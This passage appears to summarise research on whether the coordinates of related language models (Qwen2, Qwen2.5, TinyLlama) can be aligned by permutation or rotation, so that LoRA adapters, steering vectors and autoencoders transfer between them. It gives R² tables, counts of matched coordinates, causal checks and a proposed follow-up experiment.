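| Transfer | Original coordinates | Signed permutation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA accuracy, math to base | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
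| Autoencoder error, base to math | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Steering effect, base to math | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Steering effect, math to base | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The base model scored 54.9% without the adapter, so the LoRA transfer succeeded. Leaving the coordinates unchanged was best in three of the four rows. A fitted translation adds its own errors, and the autoencoder was most sensitive to them. Even in its original coordinates, the autoencoder had an error of 0.67. Under the usual definition, always predicting the mean gives an error of 1, so the autoencoder reconstructed the other model's activations poorly. Related models can share enough for a steering vector to work without sharing all the details that an autoencoder needs.

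The results are much worse for separate pretraining runs. The paper fitted maps from the activations of Qwen2-1.5B to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on new text. R² is the share of the variation a map explains, and a negative value means the map does worse than predicting the mean.

| Map between the two residual streams | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinates | −0.97 |
| Permutation | −0.74 |
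| Signed permutation | −0.72 |
| Rotation | 0.15 |
| Any linear map (ridge regression) | 0.47 |

Matched coordinates can be correlated and still give a negative R², because a permutation can't shrink its predictions when a match is weak. If two matched coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, R² is 2ρ − 1, so any correlation below 0.5 gives a negative value. On that assumption, an R² of −0.72 corresponds to a very weak average correlation of 0.14.

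In the last two rows, a rotation explains about 15% of the variation and an unrestricted linear map explains 47%. The two models therefore share a fair amount of information, but a rotation can't align most of it. An unrestricted linear map may predict well and still be useless for aligning the weights, because it can change what the model computes. Whether the two models have equivalent representations depends on which map is used to compare them.

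The paper then looked for individual coordinates that do correspond between two models, counting only those that had the same partner and the same sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and computer code. For Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 28 of 896 coordinates met this test. For two separate TinyLlama runs, 10 of 2,048 did.

To check that these matches were real, the paper pushed a coordinate far from its normal value in one model, pushed its partner in the other, and compared the resulting changes in the output scores. For the ten Qwen pairs with opposite signs, the changes had an average correlation of 0.185 at the largest push, compared with −0.010 when the sign was ignored and 0.022 for a random coordinate. The matches are real, but even these carefully selected coordinates affect the two models' outputs in mostly different ways.

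Poor matching may account for part of this. Another experiment used copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had been relabeled and then fine-tuned, so the correct match for every coordinate was known. A direct comparison of the final models recovered only 60% of the matches on average, but it used only about 500 tokens. For one pair of models, nearly 8,000 tokens were enough to recover 99%. The maps between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 used about 70,000 tokens, so too little text is a less likely explanation there.

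The Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models also differ in more than their random seed, as do the two TinyLlama runs. Two models trained on the same data might share more. The PolyPythias models would allow a cleaner test. One could align two seeds, measure the loss barrier between them, and then use the same alignment to transfer steering vectors and autoencoders. If the barrier vanished but the transfers failed, the aligned models would average well even though their features remained different.
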